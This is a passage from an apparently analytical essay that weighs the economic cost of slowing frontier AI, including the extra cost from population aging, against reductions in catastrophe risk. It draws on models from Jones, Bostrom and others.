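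Some proposals fall between the short waits and the long bans. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and add one percentage point to annual growth, the ten-year delay would cost at most about 10 percent of income. The cost would be lower if less capable AI kept improving during the delay.

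### The part that comes from aging

An aging society has lower incomes than it would have with a stable age structure, and a given loss may hurt poorer people more. How much more depends on how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, which economists usually describe with a curvature parameter. An extra dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income if the parameter is 1 (logarithmic utility), and four times as much if it is 2.

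Suppose one person earns $50,000, another earns $45,000 because of aging, and a delay in AI reduces each income by 2 percent. The first loses $1,000 and the second $900. With logarithmic utility, each dollar matters 11 percent more to the poorer person, which exactly offsets the smaller loss, so the delay hurts both equally. Being poorer because of aging therefore doesn't make a delay more harmful.

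With a curvature parameter of 2, each dollar matters about 23 percent more to the poorer person, who loses 10 percent fewer of them. The loss then hurts 11 percent more. In general,

extra harm = (1 − income lost to aging)^(1 − curvature) − 1

where 0.11 means 11 percent. Applied to the two-year delay, it makes a 2 percent loss in the aging society as bad as a 2.2 percent loss in the stable one.

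Ten percent is more than most rich countries will lose to aging in the next few decades. The OECD area's drag of 0.2 points a year adds up to about 5 percent in 25 years, and a given percentage loss would then hurt about 5 percent more. South Korea is expected to lose 16.5 percent by 2050, so the same loss would hurt 20 percent more there. If the loss came within the next five years, before most of the decline from aging, it would hurt 1 percent more in the OECD and less than 4 percent more in South Korea.

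Some people would suffer more than the averages suggest. If a government responded to aging by cutting pensions by a quarter, someone who lived only on a pension would suffer 33 percent more from a further loss, assuming a curvature of 2. The size of this effect depends on who bears the cost of aging, which is a political decision.

Health is a more important exception. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and most of the people those diseases kill are old. In the earlier example with 35 children for every 100 people of working age, the old make up 20 percent of the population at first and 28 percent after 35 years. If the death rate at each age stayed the same and all the patients were old, a year's delay in a cure would lead to about 40 percent more deaths per capita after 35 years than at the start. That is an increase of about 1 percent a year, so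 aging adds little to the harm from a delay in the next few years. Unlike the effect on income, this effect does not depend on any assumption about the value of money.

### Ways aging could matter more

AI may be worth more where workers are scarce. In the IMF's model of Asia, AI eventually adds 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points more to annual growth in the advanced economies than in the developing ones. The difference partly reflects capital and high wages, so the part due to aging is smaller. If AI added 1.3 points a year to a country's growth instead of 1, a two-year delay would lower its income by 2.6 percent instead of 2.

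The next table combines this bonus with a curvature parameter of 2. For each country, it shows the loss that would be equally bad in a stable society. The bonus applies only to South Korea, and both aging cases use incomes from around 2050, when aging will have done far more damage than it has today.

| | Three-month delay | Two-year delay | Twenty-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable age structure | 0.25 percent | 2.0 percent | 18 percent |
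| OECD average | 0.26 percent | 2.1 percent | 19 percent |
| South Korea, upper estimate | 0.39 percent | 3.1 percent | 26 percent |

Aging accounts for about 5 percent of a slowdown's cost to the average OECD country and about a third of its cost to South Korea. These fractions hardly change with the length of the delay. The amounts, which are what matter in a comparison with a risk, grow with it. For South Korea, aging adds about 1 percent of income to the cost of a two-year slowdown and 8 percent to the cost of a twenty-year ban.

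Population decline would also accumulate over a twenty-year ban. If the world's population fell by 1 percent a year, the loss of researchers would add another 1.2 percent, bringing the South Korean figure to about 27 percent.

The risk of a debt crisis adds little to the part of a slowdown's cost that is due to aging. A five-year delay might add 12 percentage points to the chance of a debt crisis in the United States by 2056, but aging accounts for less than 2 of those points. If a crisis cost half a year's income, the added risk due to aging would cost at most 1 percent of a year's income. The delay itself would cost about 50 percent of a year's income if AI eventually raised income by 10 percent.

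If AI and robots could do every job, the number of workers would no longer affect output. AI would then eliminate the whole loss from aging, and each year of delay would prolong that loss, which for South Korea in 2050 would be 16.5 percent of income a year. Yet a South Korea with a stable age structure would lose nearly as much from waiting, because the gains from such capable AI would be large whatever the birth rate. If income per person rose to 23.5 times its old trend, as it does at the far end of Jones's fastest scenario, starting 16.5 percent poorer would increase the loss from each year's delay by only 6 percent with logarithmic utility, or 21 percent with a curvature parameter of 2.

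### Who builds frontier AI and who is aging

Most developers of frontier models are in the United States, where the old-age dependency ratio will rise by 12 points by 2054, compared with 35 in Italy, 41 in China and 56 in South Korea. If an American law slowed frontier AI, aging would therefore add little to the cost for Americans but more to the cost for South Koreans and Italians, who have no say in American law.

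A slowdown could also help some of those countries. Aldasoro and colleagues report that demand for AI equipment has sharply raised its price, which hurts countries that import chips and servers. If companies bought fewer chips for training, an aging country without a chip industry could build its own data centers more cheaply and use them to run existing models.

A long slowdown would need China's agreement, and China is the only country that both builds near-frontier models and is aging very fast. But by Marois and Lutz's projections, its total burden of dependents may not rise much for decades. A pause of a few years would end long before China's age structure seriously threatened living standards.

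Chinese leaders may care about power as much as living standards, and a shrinking population matters more for power. If China's population falls at the UN's average rate for countries past their peak, it will be about 10 percent smaller after a twenty-year ban, while the United States will have kept growing. A government that hopes to replace those people with machines has a reason to reject the ban beyond its effect on income per person. Aging therefore makes a long joint halt harder to negotiate than a short one.

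### Official plans in China, Japan and South Korea

China's official AI targets depend heavily on how widely AI is used. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council called for the adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and it listed elder care among the uses. China could meet those targets with the models it has. An agreement that restricted only the training of more capable models would therefore leave this part of China's response to aging intact, although Chinese companies would still have to stop trying to overtake American ones.

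Japan has the highest old-age dependency ratio in the OECD, and none of the leading frontier AI companies is Japanese. In its December 2025 AI plan, the cabinet set the goal of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. A slowdown elsewhere would delay some of the models Japanese firms want to buy, but Japan could continue to subsidize care robots and bring existing AI into its hospitals. Japan's consent would still matter for a slowdown enforced by restricting chips, because Japanese companies make much of the equipment and materials that chip factories need.

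South Korea has the strongest demographic reason to object to a slowdown. Its government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and in 2025 it asked domestic teams to build models with at least 95 percent of the performance of the best foreign ones. But a slowdown at the frontier would make that target easier to reach if South Korean developers could keep working while the leaders waited. A worldwide limit that also applied to South Korean developers would end that advantage, but only once their models reached the limit.

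But South Korea also earns a lot from the race to develop AI. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, the AI boom has raised the prices of its exports faster than the cost of its imports, and five firms earned 43 percent of its export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27 percent two years earlier. A slowdown that reduced orders for chips would hurt those firms within months. This would give the South Korean government a reason to oppose a slowdown even if the country's birth rate were at the replacement level of 2.1 children per woman.

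## Weighing the delay against the risk for people alive today

Whether a two-year slowdown is worth losing 2 percent of income depends on how much safer it makes people. The simplest comparisons take the person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist or will exist whatever we choose, and so leaves out the generations that a catastrophe would prevent. On this view, an AI catastrophe is bad because of the people it would kill, and a delay is bad because it leaves living people poorer or lets them die of diseases that AI might have cured.

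### Pricing a small risk of death

Governments compare money with lives whenever they decide whether to pay for a safer road. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. US agencies use figures of around $10 million or more, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* The break-even point for a slowdown is then

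fall in the risk of death = income lost ÷ value of a statistical life

Someone who consumes $60,000 a year and loses 2 percent of it for one year loses $1,200. At a value of $10 million per statistical life, that is equivalent to a 0.012 percentage point change in the risk of death, or about 1 in 8,300. The loss is worth bearing if the delay reduces that person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe from 1 percent to below 0.988 percent.

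If AI eventually raises income by 10 percent, a two-year slowdown costs about 20 percent of one year's income, and a twenty-year ban costs two years' income. The table shows how many percentage points the risk would have to fall to justify each loss. The columns for aging societies add the extra harm from aging, based on incomes around 2050, and keep the American values for consumption and life.

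| Loss | Stable age structure | OECD average | South Korea, upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent of income for one year | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Two-year slowdown | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Twenty-year ban | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. If the risk is 5 percent, a two-year slowdown is worthwhile in a stable society if it reduces that risk by at least one fortieth, or about 0.12 percentage points. In South Korea, it would have to reduce the risk by about one twenty-seventh, or 0.19 points. Aging therefore changes the conclusion only for someone who believes the reduction would fall between those two figures, and nobody can estimate the effect of a slowdown that precisely.

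Population aging can also affect the value assigned to a life. The $10 million figure is for an American of about 40 with 40 years left to live. If aging reduced the average remaining lifespan to 36 years, and the value of a life fell in proportion, the break-even for the $1,200 loss would rise from 0.012 to 0.013 percentage points.

### How much to spend on safety

In the same paper, Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In 2020, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a pandemic with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person.

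In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The risk is 1 percent if they spend nothing on safety. Safety spending can eliminate at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the risk. Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. With an initial risk of 0.5 percent, the best choice is 8.3 percent of GDP. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average optimum is 8.1 percent. The best choice is to spend at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations, and nothing in 33 percent, where the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.

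These numbers, from a March 2025 draft, look too high given the paper's own value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of $56,000, the draft's figure for annual consumption, comes to about $88,000 per person over ten years. The resulting fall in risk of 0.33 points is worth only $33,000. The model appears to count ten years of spending as one year's. After correcting for this, spending 8.3 percent of GDP is best when the risk is 5 percent, not 0.5 percent, and spending 15.8 percent is best when the risk is 10 percent. At a risk of 1 percent, spending nothing is best. The case for heavy spending therefore holds at the risks in the survey of AI researchers, but not at the much lower risks Jones assumes.

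Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), they find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even if the risk is as low as Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and prominent skeptic, estimates. That figure is for removing the risk entirely, and a slowdown would remove only part of it. Still, a two-year slowdown costs about 2 percent of income for roughly a decade, so it would not need to remove much of the risk to be worthwhile.

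### How long to run a dangerous technology

Break-even calculations that use a fixed value of life work badly if AI makes people many times richer, because an extra dollar is then worth much less to them. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in a journal in 2024) accounts for this in a model where society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones describes these risk figures as "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the tradeoff works.

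It is worth running the AI for another year as long as

yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life < extra growth

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. For Americans today, Jones puts it at about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. A 1 percent risk therefore costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption, less than the 10 percent gain. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the cost would be 12 percent, and society should never switch the AI on.

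As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. Once it is worth 10, they have too much to lose and should stop developing AI. How soon they reach that point depends on the curvature parameter of their utility function.

| Curvature | Years of running the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33 percent |
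| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2 percent |

With a curvature of 2 or more, consumption can improve a year of life only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth would add only modestly to the well-being of someone who is already comfortable. If the risk comes all at once and AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent. If AI made everyone infinitely rich immediately, the highest acceptable risk would still be only 7.1 percent.

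Aging raises the acceptable extinction risk a little by making people poorer. Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to growth. At the American multiple of 6, the highest acceptable risk is 0.17 percent a year. With a curvature of 2, if aging has made people 5 percent poorer, the multiple falls to about 5.7 and the acceptable risk rises to 0.18 percent. If it has made them 16.5 percent poorer, as it may in South Korea by 2050, the multiple falls to 4.8 and the acceptable risk rises to 0.21 percent. For the same reason, Jones suggests in an interview with SIEPR that poor countries may be more willing than rich ones to gamble on AI.

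The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also helps people live longer. Jones supposes that AI halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest acceptable one-time risk then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent with a curvature of 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent with a curvature of 3. Extra years don't lose value the way extra dollars do, and Jones describes them as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

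A rough calculation shows where most of the increase comes from. The value of the future is approximately

value of the future = value of one year ÷ (discount rate + death rate)

With a discount rate of 1 percent, halving a death rate of 1 percent reduces the divisor from 2 percent to 1.5 percent and makes the future a third more valuable. People could then accept a 25 percent chance of losing that future even if AI made them no richer.

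None of this shows that a slowdown would be a mistake. The calculation compares using AI at a given risk only with never using it, and someone who would accept a 25 percent risk would still prefer 10 percent. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced, but does not model this possibility.

### Bostrom's case for launching soon

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) does include the option of waiting. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped start the academic study of existential risk, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation avoids the risk of dying in surgery but will die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including aging.

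The simplest version compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, they would have about 1,400. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − probability of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any probability below 97 percent. The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If AI medicine extended remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

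Few people want to give up superintelligence forever, and even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor building it eventually. Bostrom's more useful result is about how long to wait if safety research is making the technology less dangerous. A year's delay has two main effects on someone alive today. The person may die before the launch and miss the long life that a successful launch would have brought. But if the person survives, the launch is less likely to end in catastrophe. Waiting another year therefore pays as long as

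yearly fall in the probability of catastrophe > death rate × probability of success

More exactly, one subtracts the 0.07 percent annual death rate after a successful launch from the right-hand side, because the person also lives through the year of waiting. Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year before launch, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. If the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent, it must fall by more than 2.5 × 0.8 − 0.07, or 1.93 percentage points a year, for waiting to be worthwhile. If it falls by a tenth of its value each year, it initially falls at a rate of about 2.1 points a year, so waiting is worthwhile for eight months, until the probability reaches 18.6 percent.

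The next table gives the best delay for other cases, from the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Bostrom posted online for discussion.

| Yearly reduction in risk, as a share of the remaining risk | Initial risk 5 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
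| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense when the risk is high and progress is moderate, because very fast progress soon removes the need to wait and very slow progress means that waiting brings little benefit. If people give less weight to years in the distant future, with a discount rate of 3 percent, the eight-month delay grows to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the delay falls to zero.

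Bostrom also considers when a pause would do the most good. Researchers can learn more from a finished system than from its weaker predecessors, so he assumes that safety improves quickly for the first 0.3 years after such a system exists, more slowly for another year, and more slowly still after that. In eight scenarios with an initial risk of 20 percent, the best pause before launch is between zero and 1.3 years. He recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing before using it at scale, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He warns that a pause could move development to less careful countries or turn into a permanent ban.

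Many of the recommended pauses last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years because that is when the assumed periods of fast progress end. These lengths are only as reliable as those assumptions, for which there is no direct evidence. But the general idea still fits Amodei's proposal for a legal wait of 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model. That is roughly the kind of pause Bostrom recommends, though it could be repeated for each new model. The idea does not fit a worldwide ban on building such models, which would stop development before they exist.

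### The effect of an older population

An older population has a higher death rate, so more of its people die during each year of delay. A year of delay therefore has to reduce the risk from AI by more to be justified.

Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 percent overstates how many people would die during a short delay. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people. The rates differ because Bostrom assumes a constant death rate for life, whereas real death rates start low and rise steeply with age. The rule for waiting depends on the death rate at the time, so the lower rate is the right one for the next few years.

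The UN projects a world death rate of roughly 1 percent a year around 2050, mainly because the population will be older. Japan's rate is already about 1.3 percent. The table applies Bostrom's formula to each rate, starting from a 20 percent risk of catastrophe.

| Yearly death rate | Fall in risk needed to justify a year's wait | Best delay if the risk falls by 10 percent a year | Best delay if it falls by 50 percent a year |
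|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 percent (world today) | 0.54 points | 11.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 1.0 percent (world around 2050) | 0.73 points | 8.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.3 percent (Japan today) | 0.97 points | 6.2 years | 3.5 years |
| 2.5 percent (Bostrom) | 1.93 points | 8 months | 2.6 years |

Replacing Bostrom's death rate with the real one lengthens the best delay from eight months to 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because people alive today will become more likely to die as they age. But correcting the death rate changes the result far more than aging could, and the correction favors a slowdown.

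By mid-century, aging would shorten the best delay by almost three years if safety progress were slow, and by about five months if it were fast. Over the next five years, the world's death rate will rise by only about 0.05 percentage points, which increases the required fall in risk by 0.04 points. With slow progress, that shortens the best delay of 11 years by about seven months.

Comparing Japan with the world exaggerates the effect of low fertility, because the world's population is still young after decades of rapid growth. In a population that has stayed constant for generations, the annual death rate is 1 divided by life expectancy. At Japan's life expectancy of about 84 years, that is 1.2 percent, and the best delay with slow progress is 7 years. Low fertility has therefore shortened Japan's best delay by less than a year so far.

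In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tests a much larger change by doubling the death rate to 5 percent once a system is ready to launch. In one scenario with a 20 percent initial risk, the best pause shortens from 1.3 years to under seven months. With a 50 percent initial risk, the best pause doesn't change.

Age affects this trade-off far more for individuals than for whole populations. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying within a year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, it must fall by about 4 points a year for that person to gain from waiting. A 30-year-old's chance of dying within a year is around 0.1 percent, so almost any progress on safety makes waiting worthwhile. An aging electorate contains more people who would personally gain from an early launch, although they may not vote that way. Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote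 *full speed ahead*, says in it that he fears dying in an AI catastrophe before he turns 65, and he calls the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent."

### Is life extension plausible?

Bostrom's argument for speed depends on a medical breakthrough that nobody has come close to achieving. If AI medicine extended the average person's remaining life from 40 to 60 years, then at the death rate he uses, risk would have to fall by 0.33 percentage points a year to justify waiting, instead of 1.93.

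Bostrom could answer that even a small chance of a very long life is worth a lot. Suppose a successful launch has a 10 percent chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise leaves their lifespans unchanged. Their life expectancy is then 176 years. The 97 percent threshold falls to 77 percent, but waiting is still justified only if it lowers the risk by at least 1.4 percentage points a year. Doubts about life extension therefore weaken his argument less than one might expect, at least for people who value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth.

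A bigger problem is that the death rate in the model drops as soon as the launch succeeds, but new treatments need trials, factories and doctors. Bostrom makes this point himself when he argues that systems slightly weaker than superintelligence would not reduce mortality quickly. If rejuvenation took ten years to reach patients after a launch, many of today's 80-year-olds, who have the most urgent reason to hurry, would die before it arrived, even if the launch happened tomorrow.

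Superintelligence would also be less urgent if ordinary research or existing AI models greatly reduced deaths from aging, because people could then wait much longer for a safe version. Several readers suggested cryonics, which preserves the bodies of the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on cryonics or longevity would favor a later launch, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

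### Children, consent and unequal access

The calculation counts years of life, but people also care about what happens to others. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Bostrom replied that people also love their parents. He expects the two concerns to roughly cancel out, because concern for children favors a later launch and concern for parents favors an earlier one.

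Low fertility shifts that balance toward parents. A couple with one child may have four living parents, and many older people will have no grandchildren to give them a reason to wait. Another commenter cited falling birth rates as evidence that people care less about posterity than about the people around them. This is weak evidence, since housing costs or the lack of a partner can also keep people from having children they want. But if families do become smaller and older, concern for relatives will give people less reason to slow AI development.

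Kulveit also criticized the surgery analogy for leaving out consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but a company that launches a dangerous superintelligence decides for everyone. Bostrom answered that one can work out which choice serves people's interests without deciding who ought to make it. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but it also means that a favorable result would not entitle any company to act on it.

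The average also doesn't show who would get the longer lives. One commenter imagined that only 3,000 billionaires would get them, leaving everyone else to face the risk for almost no benefit. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off strengthens the case for speed, because people who are old, sick or poor have the least to lose and the most to gain. That holds only if the treatments reach them, and old people in countries with strained health budgets could not count on being among the first to get them. Bostrom's paper leaves out the broader question of who would benefit.

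Another commenter objected to the 97 percent threshold with a thought experiment. Killing 97 percent of humanity for certain, so that the other 3 percent could live 1,400 years, gives the same average life expectancy as a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom replied that the threshold shows only when life expectancy rises, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people on purpose may differ morally from letting a dangerous technology go ahead.

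He also said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, and that he studied it as one part of a more complicated position. A commenter added some concern for future generations to the model by assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for them. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, these people would accept 1,008 expected years of life instead of 1,120, and the best delay would grow from eight months to 11 years.

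## Weighing the delay against the risk for the long-run future

People who give future generations full weight usually hold the total view, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, no matter who has it or when they live. On this view, a happy person born in the year 3000 counts as much as one alive today.

### The astronomical-waste argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave the standard argument about delay on this view, which begins as an argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilization could support 10 billion people around each star, or 100 billion trillion people in total. If each lives for a century, humanity loses more than 10 trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling those stars.

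But extinction would lose all of those lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades removes only a tiny fraction of the future. The exchange rate is roughly

acceptable delay = fall in extinction risk × length of the future

If the future lasts a billion years, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. By the same rule, a two-year slowdown is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 2 in a billion.

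Economic losses from aging are very small compared with what is at stake in the long-run future. In the upper estimate for South Korea around 2050, aging increases the loss from a slowdown by about half. If it did so everywhere, the fall in risk needed to justify a slowdown would rise from 2 in a billion to 3 in a billion, and nobody can estimate risks that precisely. The loss is also temporary and will not make people poorer a million years from now.

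The argument supports a slowdown only if the slowdown makes extinction less likely. If slowing down let a more reckless developer take the lead and raised the risk even slightly, the same arithmetic would count against it.

### How many people the future holds

Bostrom's number is an estimate of how many people space could hold, which may be far more than will ever be born. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if world fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. About 120 billion people have been born so far, according to Spears and Geruso's book *After the Spike* (quoted in Chappell 2025), so on this path about four fifths of all human births have already happened.

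Demographic decline therefore weakens the long-run case for a slowdown, because it shrinks the future that a slowdown would protect, but that future is still large. If the 8.2 billion people alive today have 40 years left on average, they have about 330 billion years of life left together. Another 20 to 30 billion people living 80 years each would add 1,600 to 2,400 billion. The loss from extinction would then be six to eight times as large as on the person-affecting view, and a two-year slowdown would have to reduce the risk by only 0.015 to 0.02 percentage points, instead of 0.12.

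The projection assumes that birth rates stay low for centuries. They could rise if groups that have many children become a larger share of the population, or if new technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly even in the groups where it is highest, and that washing machines and disposable diapers did not stop the decline.

He also points out that something other than AI could end humanity. If the risk of extinction is the same in every century,

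expected number of future centuries = (1 − risk per century) ÷ risk per century

If the risk is 20 percent per century, humanity can expect to last four more centuries. Reducing the risk from AI by one percentage point is then worth about four years of delay, rather than Bostrom's 10 million. If the risk is 1 percent per century, the same reduction is worth about 100 years. Bostrom's figure therefore holds only if humanity is in what some philosophers call a time of perils, in which the risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there.

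### Yearly risk and one-off risk

If humanity is in a time of perils, it matters how long the danger lasts. Some risks build up for as long as a situation continues. While countries have nuclear weapons, for example, every year brings some chance of a war. Economists call this state risk. Transition risk comes once, when somebody builds a new technology without knowing what it will do. State risk grows with time:

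total risk = 1 − e^(−yearly risk × years)

Suppose that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and other existing dangers carry an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, and that safe advanced AI would eliminate that risk. A two-year delay then adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, and a twenty-year ban adds 2 points. If launching the AI carries a one-off risk of 5 percent, and two years of safety research reduce that to 4.5 percent, the delay removes 0.5 points of risk and adds 0.2, so it is worthwhile. A century-long ban cannot be worthwhile on these numbers, because it adds 9.5 points and could remove at most 5.

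*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two risks from AI, the monthly danger of running an existing model and the danger of moving to a stronger one. Slower development spreads the same gains in capability over more months, so by itself it adds months of the first risk and leaves the second unchanged. It makes people safer only if developers use the time to learn how to control their models.

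Gan models a developer that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then repeats the path it would have taken at full speed, up to a year late. Because computing power doubles every six months in the model, a developer that starts a year late can repeat the path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, which leaves more for safety research. The modeled chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The 75 percent figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. If the true benefit were only a hundredth as large, it would still exceed the 0.1 percentage points of background risk from waiting a year.

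A two-year pause adds 0.2 points of background risk in young and old societies alike, so this risk counts against delay in general. Demographic decline makes the pause more dangerous only if the decline prolongs the time of perils.

### Stagnation at a dangerous level

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that stagnation could endanger humanity's long-run future. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* traces the argument to two premises, that new ideas get harder to find and that countries have fewer children as they get richer. Together they imply that progress eventually stops, as in Jones's Empty Planet. If it stops when people can build terrible weapons but cannot reliably defend against them, humanity stays in danger, and even a small yearly risk adds up to a large one.

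How much longer the danger would last depends on how much research safety requires. In the simple version of Jones's model, knowledge depends only on the total number of years people have lived. If a constant population would need a certain number of years to make itself safe, a population that falls by 1 percent a year needs

years needed = −100 × ln(1 − years for a constant population ÷ 100)

The table adds the extra risk of extinction at 0.1 percent a year.

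| Years to safety, constant population | Years to safety, population falling 1 percent a year | Extra risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5 | 0.05 points |
| 20 | 22 | 0.2 points |
| 50 | 69 | 1.8 points |
| 90 | 230 | 12 points |
| 100 or more | Never | Extinction is certain eventually |

If safety is a century of research away, a shrinking population with only human researchers will never reach it. AI that could do the research would make safety reachable, so MacAskill's argument is a good reason to reject a permanent ban on such AI. But it is a very weak argument against a short slowdown. Over two years, a population that shrinks by 1 percent a year does about a week's worth of research at today's pace less than a constant population. Making up that week would add 0.002 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The shortfall grows to nearly two years of research over twenty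 years, which would add about 0.2 points, and to 37 years of research over a century.

Even the long-run figures may be too high, because a smaller population may be less dangerous to itself. Kuruc (2023), in *Population Flows and the Speed of History*, considers a world in which anyone could build a deadly pathogen and one person in 100,000 is evil enough to do it. Halving the population would then halve the yearly risk. A shrinking population would take longer to reach safety but face the same total risk on the way, so the extra risk in the first four rows of the table would disappear. This reasoning fits lone attackers better than nuclear war, which depends on a few governments, or asteroid strikes, which don't depend on population size.

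### Growing out of danger

Economic growth may also shorten the dangerous period by making people willing to pay more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, combine the two ideas. They start by assuming that the yearly risk depends on how advanced technology is:

total exposure = sum, over all levels of technology, of (yearly risk at that level × years spent there)

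If humanity will pass through every level of technology anyway, faster progress means spending less time at each, which reduces total exposure to risk provided the danger eventually fades. If progress stops for good, the yearly risk never goes away, and even a low risk eventually makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924 over and over. The yearly risk may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again each time, and eventually one would go wrong.

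They then let people give up some consumption to reduce the risk. As in Jones's model of a dangerous AI, people become more cautious as they get richer. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls, as pollution often does when countries develop. This growing caution saves humanity only if the curvature parameter is above 1. Otherwise people's willingness to pay rises too slowly, and a catastrophe eventually happens.

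In the paper's main example, the economy grows by 2 percent a year, the curvature is 1.5, and the yearly risk today is about 0.1 percent. Humanity then has a 65 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same method, delaying all technology by two years would lower it by about 0.13 points.

Aging adds much less than that. If it slows growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, incomes would be about 4 percent lower after twenty years, which is equivalent to losing two years of growth at 2 percent. Even if AI would have made up that entire loss, and falling behind in income were as dangerous as falling behind in technology, aging would add only 0.13 points to the harm from a twenty-year ban and about 0.01 points to the harm from a two-year slowdown.

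The argument also applies poorly to a slowdown in AI, because it is about speeding up or slowing down all technology at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that holding back dangerous technologies while supporting protective ones could make people safer. A limit on training frontier models would let most work on vaccines and pandemic detection continue.

The result may also change if the danger comes from building something new (a transition risk). Speed makes no difference if each new technology carries the same risk however quickly people develop it, but slower is safer if haste makes each one riskier. In slides for a January talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) list "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk. Misaligned AI is therefore at least partly a transition risk, the kind of danger for which their case for speed is weakest.

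Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also relies on governments tightening safety rules as people get richer. According to a forum *Summary* of another of Thorstad's papers, he objected to Aschenbrenner's 2020 model because it makes consumption the source of risk, whereas new technology plausibly causes the worst dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model avoids this objection.

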